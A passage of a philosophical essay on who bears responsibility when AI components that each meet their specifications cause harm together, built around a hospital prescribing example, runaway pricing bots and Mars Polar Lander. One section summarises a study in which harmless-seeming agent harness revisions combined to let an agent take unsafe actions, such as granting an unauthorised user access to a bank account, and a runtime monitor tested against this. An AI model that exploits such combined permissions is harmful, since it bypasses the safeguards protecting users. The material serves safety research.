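# Developers' Responsibility for Harm from Interactions among AI Components That Are Not Agents

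## Agents, components and the kinds of responsibility

A company that deploys an AI system usually combines a language model or some other predictive model with databases, filters, fixed rules and outside services, many of them from other companies. The combined system can injure someone even when each part does exactly what its maker specified. Moral philosophers have traditionally explained responsibility for an injury by looking for an agent, a being that acts on its own aims and beliefs, and asking whether it acted wrongly. A filter is a non-agent component because it processes inputs but does not act for reasons of its own. Philosophers therefore consider the people who built the parts, combined them or used the resulting system. They disagree about whether these people are morally responsible for harm that comes only from the combination, and about their duties to others before any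 harm occurs. Agent-focused theories hold that only the actions of agents can be morally right or wrong. Interaction-focused revisions extend moral judgement to interactions and arrangements, including arrangements of non-agents.

### Two modules in a hospital

A hospital's prescribing system might contain two automatic modules. Module A shortens the medication list by hiding any drug that the pharmacy has not dispensed for 30 days, so that doctors don't have to read through old entries such as last winter's antibiotics. Module B orders the standard drug for a given condition unless the medication list shows a conflicting drug.

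Some patients receive an injection every three months, and the drug stays active in the body throughout. A hides the injection from the list thirty days after each dose, so it is missing for about two months, until the next dose. If B handles an order for such a patient during that time, it finds no conflict on the list and orders a drug that is dangerous in combination with the injection.

Neither module has a bug, and each meets its specification. The hospital treats 50,000 patients a year. With both modules running, ten of them, or one in 5,000, suffer harm. With A alone, doctors check the full record before writing the orders themselves, and no patient comes to harm. With B alone, the injection stays on the list and B withholds the order. The ten injuries are interaction harm, meaning harm that occurs when components operate together and would not occur if any one of them were absent.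 How often real systems produce harm purely through interaction is an empirical question.

Three roles matter for what follows. A component maker builds one part, an integrator joins parts into a working system, and a deployer, here the hospital, puts the system to use. One firm can fill several of these roles, and the case changes with who fills them:

1. In the single-developer variant, one company writes both modules and joins them.
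2. In the three-firm variant, one company makes A, another makes B, and a third, which wrote neither, joins them.
3. In the run-time variant, a piece of software picks modules from a catalogue while the system is running, according to the task at hand. It picks A and B. No person chose the pairing.

The run-time variant still has two makers and a deployer, but nobody clearly fits the description of integrator. Somebody wrote the software that selects components, and somebody admitted A and B to the catalogue, but neither of them joined A to B.

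### Three meanings of "agent"

In a very broad sense, anything that affects something else is an agent, including acid and rain, but philosophers usually mean something much narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which in most cases means acting for a reason. Davidson added a causal theory, on which behaviour is intentional action when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause the behaviour in the right way. In an example from Brey's (2014) *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, John performs an action when he drinks milk because he fears that he is dehydrating and believes that milk will quench his thirst, but his blinking because sand has got into his eye is mere behaviour.

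The strict sense allows for things people do without meaning to. On the usual view, someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has done both, although only turning on the light was intentional. The same distinction applies to developers, who write a 30-day rule on purpose but never intend anyone's injury.

On the standard conception that Brey sets out, a moral agent is an agent that can also reason and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect to meet moral standards, and that is responsible for what it does. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) uses the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is an agent, since it behaves purposefully and responds to its surroundings, but nobody can fairly blame it. It may still be a moral patient, a being that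 can be wronged or harmed in a way that matters for its own sake. The people in the hospital's beds are also moral patients, whether or not they can act at the time.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) give a weaker definition that requires no mental states. An agent must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. Floridi and Sanders hold that a thing has these properties only relative to a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to take into account.

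Whether a machine counts as an agent can depend on the level of abstraction at which it is observed, as Donald Michie's matchbox machine of 1961 shows. The machine learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move, took beads out after a loss and put more in after a win. The machine is adaptable, and therefore an agent, only at the level of a spectator who watches the games and sees its way of choosing moves change with experience. Someone who looks into the boxes sees one unchanging procedure for handling beads.

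Module A comes close to being an agent by this standard. It responds when the pharmacy records a dose. On day 31 it hides the drug although nobody has touched the system, so it also changes state without a stimulus, unless the observer counts the clock as one. It fails only on adaptability, because the 30-day rule never changes. A version that adjusted the period based on how often doctors reopened hidden entries would pass, at least for an observer who could not read its code. It is hard to believe that such a small engineering change could shift any moral responsibility away from A's maker.

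Floridi and Sanders would not say that it does, because they separate the question of who can be a moral agent from the question of who is responsible. They count anything that meets their three conditions and can act for good or evil as a moral agent, even if it has no free will or mind. On their view, a misbehaving program can be censured by being modified or deleted. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply that uses their levels of abstraction, argues that a program run by a table of rules it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Modules A and B are both programs of this kind.

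The engineering sense of "AI agent" is newer and less settled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the term has no widely accepted definition, though recent proposals overlap a good deal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, includes only systems that perform most of their tasks independently, which in practice means that they can write to a computer and choose their own tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such products, defines an autonomous AI agent as software in which a language model keeps a persistent state, plans in several steps towards a user's goal, calls outside tools, and acts without a person's approval at each step. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) excludes systems that merely map an input to an output and systems that handle each input without memory of the previous one.

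The three senses sort familiar components quite differently.

| Component | Strict sense | Floridi and Sanders's sense | Engineering sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | No | No: it responds but never changes its rule | No |
| Classifier that flags suspicious X-rays | No | Only if it retrains itself in use | No |
| Memory store | No | Only if its rules for keeping and deleting entries change with use | No |
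| Pricing rule | No | Only if it learns from sales | No |
| Language model with tools | Disputed | Yes, if stored experience changes how it behaves | Yes |

Some definitions are looser than any of these. AI textbooks sometimes count a thermostat as an agent because it senses a temperature and acts to change it. An instrumentalist like Daniel Dennett attributes beliefs wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour, and so might say that module B believes the list is complete. That description would add little, because B's one-sentence rule already predicts everything it does.

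Some biologically minded philosophers relax the strict sense of agency differently. They grant a minimal agency to bacteria, which regulate their exchanges with their surroundings to stay alive and need no mental representation of a goal to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, the best-known version of this view requires a metabolism that maintains itself. By that standard, artificial systems do not have even minimal agency.

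Researchers still disagree about the entry marked "disputed" in the table. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, meaning language models that store their plans and observations as text and consult them before acting, can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. One can reason about what such a system will do from the English sentences in its memory. The paper concedes that a philosopher who ties belief to the internal workings of human psychology may reject this conclusion. Formosa and colleagues hold that current systems lack even basic agency, because their designers fix their objectives and the systems cannot shape their own engagement with the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. It also points out that a model's words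 may refer to things in the world without the model meaning anything by them. The entries in the hospital's medication list, for example, refer to real drugs in real bodies, although the list has no beliefs. Stored sentences that steer behaviour are therefore not enough for belief, and the case for language agents has to rest on how they use those sentences in planning. Evidence on that is thin, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, acknowledges that little is available on how memory, tools and action affect the cognitive status of these models.

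*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and computer scientists, records a proposal by the philosopher Jeff Sebo that eases the dispute somewhat. Sebo distinguishes minimal agency (goal-directed, adaptive behaviour), intentional agency (which adds beliefs, desires and intentions) and rational agency (which adds the ability to revise these in response to reasons). He suggests asking which of these capacities matters for the question at hand. Rational agency, or something near it, is what matters for blame, and a language model could have beliefs without having that capacity.

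The term "multi-agent" can easily mislead here. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agentic AI as an ecosystem of autonomous agents under a central orchestrator, a program that coordinates their work. But by the engineers' definition, each agent needs a persistent state and outside tools, so each comes with a memory store and several programs that are not agents in any demanding sense. Filters, queues and permission checks sit between the agents. Module A could serve unchanged as the memory filter of a "multi-agent" hospital assistant, and module B as one of its tools. If the sceptics about language models are right, such a system contains no agents in the strict sense, even if its makers say it does. Whether the whole system might be an agent although its parts are not is a separate question.

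### Five kinds of responsibility

"The integrator is responsible for the ten injuries" can mean several things, and a speaker may accept one of them and deny another. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) build on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and distinguish causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Interaction harm needs a slightly different classification, with five kinds.

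Causal responsibility is being a cause of what happened. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. In the hospital, one such set consists of A's rule, B's rule, a patient who had the injection more than 30 days ago, and a condition for which the standard drug conflicts with it. If either rule is removed, the remaining conditions no longer suffice. Both modules are therefore causes, and the test does not rank them by importance. Things and events can be causally responsible as well as people, so this kind of responsibility implies no criticism. It takes further argument to establish whether a developer's writing of a module also counts as a cause of the injury.

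Blame responsibility means being a fitting target of blame for something that has happened. Only moral agents can bear it. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems because such systems cannot choose to do otherwise than they do, and so are not voluntary actors, but include institutions, whose moral agency they trace to the individual people in them. This matters for the hospital case, where companies may hold every role. Within moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues also distinguish attributability (being the author of an outcome) from accountability (being liable to moral sanction for it). Blame responsibility, as used here, is accountability.

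A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and it exists before any harm occurs. Lawyers measure it by what a reasonable person doing the same job would have done. Porter and colleagues contrast it with an absolute duty, which applies regardless of the effort, time or cost involved. People can owe a duty of care morally whether or not a statute imposes it. A breach of duty and harm can each occur without the other. An integrator that never considers how A and B might affect each other may breach its duty even if, by luck, no patient with the injection needs the standard drug that year. Ten patients may be injured without any breach if the integrator checked the pair as thoroughly as anyone could ask.

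Answerability without fault means owing an explanation, repair or compensation for a harm one is not to blame for. It is common in everyday morality. A guest who trips on a loose stair and breaks a vase has done nothing wrong, but most people would think badly of a guest who neither apologized nor helped pick up the pieces. A hospital that acted carefully can likewise owe the ten patients an account of what happened and treatment for its effects. Answerability falls on people and institutions, so it differs from what Floridi and Sanders call accountability, which they attribute to the artificial agent itself. Such an agent cannot explain or compensate for anything.

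Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction or an order to pay. It may depend on fault, as in negligence law, or not, as under strict liability. A court can therefore hold a company liable for an injury without finding that anyone there deserves blame, and some blameworthy conduct breaks no law. As Porter and colleagues observe, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so for now only a person or an organisation can be liable for what modules A and B do.

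### Control and knowledge

Blame is the most demanding of the five kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have had some causal influence over the outcome, been able to foresee and consider it, and been free to act differently. Many writers group causal influence and freedom to act differently as control, because both concern whether the outcome was up to the person. That leaves two conditions, control and knowledge, a pairing that goes back to Aristotle.

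When an organisation automates its work, control can move from one person to another. In large public agencies, tax inspectors and welfare officers once had some discretion in applying the rules to the person in front of them. As software took over student loans, benefits and speeding fines, that discretion passed to the managers and programmers who turned policy into code. Something similar has happened in the hospital, where a doctor once chose the drug and might have asked the patient about injections. Now B places the order, and whoever wrote B's rule made the choice in advance for thousands of patients they would never meet.

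Under the knowledge condition, ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have known that their conduct might lead to harm. What they could have known depends partly on what the profession has already learned. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, on the internet as an experiment. It multiplied much faster than he expected. Few people then had any experience of such programs, so it is debatable whether he was negligent. Nobody could offer the same excuse today. Similarly, each published accident caused by interactions among components makes ignorance of such harm a weaker excuse for later developers.

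In the single-developer variant, both conditions look easy to satisfy. The company can change either module. It also has both specifications, and anyone who compared them with long-acting injections in mind would find the conflict. The company may still argue that nobody had a reason to make that comparison.

In the three-firm variant, control and knowledge are divided among different parties. A's maker can change the 30-day rule but may never have heard of B. The integrator has the documentation for both modules. It cannot rewrite them, but it can refuse to join them, or it can connect B to the unfiltered record instead. The hospital can switch the system off and is the first to see the injured patients, but it may have read neither specification. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

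The knowledge condition is hardest to meet in the run-time variant, because before the first injury nobody knew that A and B would run together. The developer of the selecting software did know that it would combine modules no one had tried in combination, and the hospital may have known that it was buying such a system. If such general knowledge is not enough to justify blame for a particular injury, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for someone to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such gaps would grow as computer systems became more complex and people less able to control them directly. His argument concerns control, but the run-time variant shows that ignorance can also create a gap, even when each module is simple enough to describe in a sentence. Even then, only blame is missing, because the hospital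 can still owe the ten patients an explanation, and the developer of the selecting software may have had a duty to limit what it could combine.

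## Harm that no component causes alone

### Four configurations

To find out whether the hospital's ten injuries are interaction harm, an investigator would compare four versions of the same year: one with neither module, one with A alone, one with B alone and one with both. Let h stand for the number of patients injured. With neither module, doctors read the complete medication list and write every order themselves, and no patient comes to harm in this way. The figures for the other versions are already known, so

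h(neither) = 0, h(A) = 0, h(B) = 0, h(both) = 10.

These numbers allow the investigator to split the harm into what each module does separately and what the pair does together. The separate effect of A is h(A) − h(neither), the change A makes when it is the only module in the hospital. The separate effect of B is h(B) − h(neither). Whatever these leave unexplained is the interaction term, I:

h(both) = h(neither) + [h(A) − h(neither)] + [h(B) − h(neither)] + I

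Solving for I gives

I = h(both) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither) = 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10.

Both separate effects are zero, so the interaction term accounts for all ten injuries. Real cases will often be mixed. Suppose the hospital would have one injury with neither component, three with A alone, two with B alone and ten with both. One injury would then have happened anyway, A would add two, B would add one, and the combination would add the remaining six.

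In mixed cases, the size of the interaction term also depends on how one expects separate effects to combine. If there were 5 injuries with neither module, 10 with either one alone and 20 with both, subtraction would give an interaction term of 5. But each module alone doubles the injuries, and two doublings turn 5 into 20, so a statistician who multiplies risks would find no interaction. The original hospital case does not have this ambiguity, because multiplying zero injuries cannot produce ten.

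The comparison also requires specifying what happens when a module is missing. Without B, doctors order the drugs, and h(A) is zero only because they check the full record. If they worked from A's shortened list instead, A alone might injure several patients a year, and the interaction term would shrink. The four numbers therefore depend on the workplace and the people in it, as well as on the modules.

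The harm also depends on the order in which the two modules run. If B read the medication list each morning before A shortened it, both would run for years without injuring anyone. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, measured how much order can matter among language models. They gave four copies of a model different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, and had them consider invented loan applications one after another, each seeing the earlier opinions. With a small model, changing only the order of the roles moved the approval rate by more than 25 percentage points. When the four copies voted independently, the effect of order disappeared. Filters and queues also give different results in different orders.

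### Component failure, added harms and misuse

Three other kinds of harm resemble the hospital's, and the four numbers help with two of them. The second row of the table describes a faulty version of B that ignores the medication list. It would injure about 15 patients with or without A, because it would endanger them during all three months between injections, not just the two in which A hides the entry.

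| Case | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital as described | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B ignores the list | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Each module injures different patients | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Either module is enough to injure the same patients | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

A failed component often causes harm on its own, as in the second row, but not always. Suppose A's specification called for hiding drugs after 100 days and a bug made it hide them after 30. The numbers would again be 0, 0, 0 and 10, even though A had failed. Comparing the four configurations shows the effect of removing a part, but whether a part failed depends on what its specification required. The hard case for a theory of responsibility is the one in which both parts meet their specifications and removing either would prevent the harm.

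Harms merely add up when the total equals the sum of the harms each module would cause alone, as in the third row. An investigator can then trace each injury to one module and consider only that module's maker. The injuries themselves must add up, not just their causes. For example, two modules might each delay a treatment by an hour when only a two-hour delay is dangerous. The delays add up, but neither module would hurt anyone alone, so the result is interaction harm.

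Misuse can produce the same pattern as the hospital case. Someone who knew about the 30-day rule could wait until day 31 after a patient's injection and then enter a diagnosis that makes B order the dangerous drug. The injury would require both modules, but it would also have an ordinary explanation, that an agent meant to cause it. In the original case, nobody intends the injury, and the hospital uses the system for its intended purpose.

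### Splitting the injuries between the modules

Since the separate effects are zero, they offer no basis for dividing the ten injuries between A and B. A common method for dividing a joint result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out what a coalition achieves. It imagines the parts arriving one at a time and assigns to each the change that follows its arrival. If A arrives first, A adds nothing and B then adds ten. If B arrives first, B adds nothing and A adds ten. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders. For A this is

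½[h(A) − h(neither)] + ½[h(both) − h(B)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5,

and the same calculation gives 5 for B.

The equal split follows from two rules in Shapley's method. The shares must add up to the total, and parts that make the same difference in every combination must receive the same share. In the hospital example, these two rules are enough to give each part a share of 5. The calculation uses no information about the makers. If a pharmacist had written to A's maker about long-acting injections and the maker had thrown the letter away, A's share would still be 5.

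The shares also depend on how one counts the parts. B's maker might deliver its module as two programs, one that checks the list and one that places the order. If the injuries now require A and both programs, each of the three gets a share of 3⅓, and the total for B's maker rises from 5 to 6⅔ even though the software does the same thing as before. One could instead assign all ten injuries to whichever module the hospital installed last, or assign each module every injury that removing it would have prevented, which makes ten for A and ten for B. Any of these conventions might be a starting point for sharing a repair bill fairly, but finding a maker at fault requires facts about what the makers knew and could have done.

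### An experiment on agent harnesses

The hospital case is invented, but *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from direct tests of the four configurations that such combinations arise in software. The tests involved harnesses, the software around a language model that determines what the model observes, remembers and can do. The components studied were memory, prompts and skills (stored instructions and reusable procedures), and tools. Some harnesses revise these components from experience, and each revision stays in place for later tasks.

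An example in the paper shows how two harmless revisions can combine. One adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and the other stores a bank account in memory. A standing rule allows the group to use the account. Together, the revisions let Bob into the account. Neither does so alone, because without the first he has no authorisation and without the second there is no account for him to reach.

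The researchers produced revisions with existing methods for improving each kind of component, and wrote none of them as attacks. They then paired revisions to different components and ran a user's request in four configurations: the original harness (00), the first revision alone (10), the second alone (01) and both (11). The language model, the request and the rest of the harness stayed the same. They chose the pairs before anyone looked at the results for 11, so they could not favour pairs that failed.

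Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which the original harness was safe and each revision on its own was safe and still allowed the system to do the task. Among these, they counted a failure only when configuration 11 produced a safety violation absent from the other three configurations. They also examined the tool calls and their effects for evidence that the combination caused the violation. A language model can behave differently when run twice on the same request, so a chance violation in configuration 11 could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of an interaction.

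They repeated the procedure with sets of three revisions. Each set has eight configurations, and a failure counted only if the other seven were all acceptable. A hospital version of a three-way failure would need a B that searches the doctors' notes as well as the medication list, and a further module, C, that summarises the notes and leaves out routine injections. With only A and B, the injection still appears in the notes, with only B and C, it still appears on the list, and with only A and C, doctors check the full record. The dangerous order results only when all three are present, so a developer who tested every pair would find nothing wrong.

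| Test environment | Combinations tried | Passed the filter | Failed only together | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, pairs | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, pairs | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, pairs | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |
| AgentDojo, sets of three | 540 | 138 | 15 | 10.9% |
| Agent Security Bench, sets of three | 681 | 578 | 3 | 0.5% |

The failures are good evidence that revisions that pass every individual check can be unsafe together, but the failure rates are much less informative. All 60 AgentDojo requests were variants of one banking task, calculating a refund. The revisions were one change to memory, nine to prompts and one to tools, and every pair included the tool change. The 157 eligible pairs are therefore far from 157 independent trials, and a different tool change might have produced no failures or many more. In Agent-SafetyBench,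 only eleven pairs passed the filter, and two failures in eleven are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 48%.

Agent Security Bench had the broadest coverage, with 47 tasks across ten simulated jobs such as finance, medicine and system administration. The researchers constructed these pairings too. For each job they chose in advance one new capability with serious consequences, such as shutting down a system, and dropped tasks whose wording might have authorised its use. Zhang and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how common such failures are in any deployed system. They also used only one language model, Qwen3-32B, which is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model might recognise a dangerous combination more often, or might use it more effectively.

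The failures in the experiment were violations in simulated environments, and nobody was hurt. The language model carried out the harmful step, so a philosopher who counts language models as agents could object that an agent was involved. But the same model was present in all four configurations, and the difference between the safe and unsafe runs was a change to stored text or tools. The paper also tests a monitor that checks combinations while the system is running.

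### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Experiments can find particular combinations that fail. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a proof to identify the structure that makes such failures possible. In Spera's model, a system has a set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile. Rules specify which capabilities together make another available. The closure of a set of capabilities S, written cl(S), contains everything in S and everything the rules add when applied until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

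The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Only f is forbidden, and the single rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

The union of the first two sets is unsafe even though each set is safe on its own. In the hospital example, u₁ could represent hiding the injection, u₂ ordering drugs based on the visible list, and f placing the dangerous order.

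The result depends on the joint requirement. If every rule had just one prerequisite, any chain of rules leading to f would begin with a single capability from one of the two original sets, and that set would have been unsafe on its own. A developer who draws a system as a diagram of arrows, each running from one capability to another that it is enough to produce, therefore cannot represent this kind of failure without adding an artificial element that stands for "both".

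Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known that joint conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into dangerous ones. Spera's contribution is to apply the point to AI systems built from modules, where it means that checking each module separately cannot guarantee the safety of the whole. Spera also claims that better component design cannot fix the problem, but the proof does not support this. If A's maker changed its rule to keep long-acting drugs on the list, the ten injuries would stop. However, no test of A alone would show the maker that the change was needed.

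In the model, new capabilities never cancel old ones, so removing a capability from a safe set always leaves a safe set. This is false for the protective parts of real systems. If the hospital removed the conflict check from B and kept the rest of the module, patients would be in more danger than before. The model therefore captures harm that the parts jointly make possible better than harm from one part disabling another's protection. The hospital case also involves the second kind of harm, because A withholds information that B's check needs, and it fits the model only if one describes the withholding as a capability.

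The proof shows that safe sets can have an unsafe union, but not how often they do. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, drawn from two public datasets, and looked for joint dependencies, which are steps that need several earlier capabilities at once. In the paper's example of booking a trip, finding the best price requires the customer's profile, the flight search and the hotel search. Joint dependencies appeared in 42.6% of the records (47.4% in the first dataset and 36.5% in the second). An automatic rule identified the dependencies in the first dataset, and two people who labelled a tenth of the sample by hand largely agreed with each other. The second dataset came with its own labels. Spera planned to repeat the count on two further datasets but had no results from them when the paper appeared.

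Most joint dependencies are the reason for building a system from parts, and needing both a flight search and a hotel search is not dangerous. The 42.6% figure therefore measures how often the structure in the proof occurs, and Spera notes that it does not show that any safety incident took place. Estimating a rate of harm would require knowing how many of the joint results are things nobody should have.

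### Two booksellers

A well-known case from 2011 involved two simple components. The biologist Michael Eisen reported it in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). A member of his laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen watched the prices for about a week and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

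Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

a rise of nearly 27% a day. At that rate a book priced at $135 would pass $23 million in 51 days. If the product had been below 1, the same loop would have driven the prices down. In ILAB's *The genetics of book price design*, a bookseller comments that falling prices are in fact the usual result of automated pricing, as each seller undercuts the next.

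Either rule would have been harmless against a seller who kept a fixed price. Profnath would have settled just below that price, and bordeebook about 27% above it. Both policies also made some commercial sense. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere. Eisen inferred this from the prices alone, without seeing the sellers' software or hearing their reasons.

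The price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97, its usual multiple of profnath's price. Someone had evidently noticed the error, though perhaps at only one of the two firms. A week later, The Register (2011) found bordeebook offering a used copy for $956.98, while a larger seller had one in better condition for $197.67.

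There is no sign that anyone paid the inflated price, so the case is better evidence for the mechanism than for harm. It differs from the hospital case in a way that matters for responsibility, because nobody joined the two pricing rules, whereas the hospital's modules had an integrator in two of the three variants. The rules interacted because both sellers listed the same book on the same website, and each rule took the other's output as its input. A maximum price in either rule would have stopped the spiral. Eisen remarks that neither rule checked whether its prices were sensible, so it is debatable whether the rules were working properly at all.

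### Accidents without component failure

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that accidents can happen even when every component works. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she uses the engineering definition of reliability, the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A component fails when it does not meet them. If a driver brakes too late to avoid a collision, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can therefore have one without the other. A chemical plant, for example, may reliably make its product while releasing poison into the neighbourhood. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that engineers have to control it at that level.

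Older theories mostly explained accidents by things that broke. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, several independent failures can combine in ways that operators cannot follow. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that parts can combine to cause an accident even when none of them has failed. They also reject Perrow's view that such accidents are inevitable, arguing that designers can often remove the hazard or loosen the connections between parts. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply Leveson's approach to AI. A model's scores on tests of accuracy, fairness or robustness describe a component, and in their view good scores do not show that the system around the model is safe.

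One of Leveson's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. The ship had left port with its bow doors open. A sister ship had once safely made the crossing from Dover with its doors open, so the open doors alone were not enough to capsize the ship. The water was also shallow, the ship was moving fast, and the car deck had no partitions to stop water from running to one side. Leveson says that the people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable each decided "reliably" on the information they had. That may be fair to the planners, but the crew member whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin, which most people would call a failure. The case therefore supports her point about interaction better than her point about failure.

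The loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, on 3 December 1999 seems to be a purer case of harm that no component causes alone. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the project, appointed a review board, which set out the probable cause in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the craft was still on its parachute, and the jolt typically made the sensors falsely signal contact for 5 to 33 milliseconds.

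The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds. Two positive readings in a row set a stored value to "true", meaning that the leg had touched down. The value stayed "true" after the false signal ended. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software began to allow an engine shutdown. It first tested whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position, and the sensors passed because they were reading correctly by then. The software then shut down the engines because the stored value was still "true". The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

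The board had little doubt about this cause but could not exclude others, because the lander sent no data during its descent. In two tests that supported this explanation, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander under Mars-like temperatures, and each time at least one leg produced a signal long enough to cause the early shutdown. They had first found the problem by accident, when someone testing that lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines cut out later.

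In the four-configuration test, the two parts are the false signal and the stored value that the software did not clear. The craft lands safely if it has neither, if it has the false signal but its software clears the value, or if it has the original software but its sensors send no false signal. It is destroyed only when both parts are present. The loss therefore resulted from an interaction, although it harmed a spacecraft and not a person.

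It is less clear that no component failed. The sensors did what such sensors normally do, and the software met its written specification, which called for a landing signal after two consecutive positive readings from a working sensor. But the system requirements also barred the software from using touchdown data above a certain height, at first 12 metres and later 40, and JPL found that this rule was missing from the software specification. Judged by the system requirements, then, the program failed, and the board wrote of "software errors" and said that the program had not behaved as intended.

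In a report on classifying failures in complex systems, Ladkin argues that whether a failure belongs to a component or to an interaction depends on how one divides the system. If the sensors and the touchdown program count as two components, the failure lies in their interaction, but if they count as a single landing detector, that detector failed, because it reported a landing at 40 metres.

The same holds for the hospital. Modules A and B each meet their specifications, but A's specification doesn't cover drugs that stay active for three months. If it had required A to keep every active drug on the list, the same software would have been defective. Under Leveson's definition, a component with no requirements cannot fail, and one with very few can hardly fail. Since makers usually write the specifications for their own components, showing that a component met its specification does not settle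 whether its maker is responsible.

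## The argument that only agents' actions matter morally

Neither module A nor module B owes the hospital's patients anything. Only something that can recognise a duty and act on it can have one, and agent-focused and interaction-focused theorists agree that a filter or a pricing rule cannot do this. They disagree about what duties and other moral judgements can be about.

### Bearers and objects of duty

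The bearer of a duty is whoever has to fulfil it, and its object is whatever it concerns. A lifeguard has a duty to know where the current off a beach runs and to keep swimmers out of it. The lifeguard bears this duty and owes it to the swimmers, while the current is only its object. Kant made a similar distinction between duties to a being and duties with regard to it.

An interaction among components can be the object of a duty in this sense. If the integrator ought to check how A and B work together, it owes that duty to the patients and fulfils it by examining the interaction. An agent-focused theorist can accept this, because if the integrator never checks, the wrong lies in its neglect. Interaction-focused theorists also hold that the interaction itself can be morally bad, or can require correction, even if no agent has done anything wrong. The two sides therefore disagree about a case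 in which everyone acted as they should have and ten patients still came to harm. The agent-focused theorist thinks the patients were terribly unlucky but no wrong occurred, while the interaction-focused theorist thinks the arrangement was morally defective before anyone knew about it.

### The argument in five steps

The agent-focused view seems to lead to a surprising conclusion about interaction harm:

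1. Only an agent's action can be wrong.
2. An interaction among components is not an agent's action.
3. Building each component was careful, and harmless taken alone.
4. People are responsible only for their own wrongs, and only within the limits of their control and knowledge.
5. So nobody is responsible for interaction harm.

"Action" has to include omissions here, since a nurse can do wrong by never bringing a patient's medicine. "Responsible" has to mean open to blame. People can owe an apology or a repair without having done wrong, so premise 4 would be false if "responsible" included being answerable without fault.

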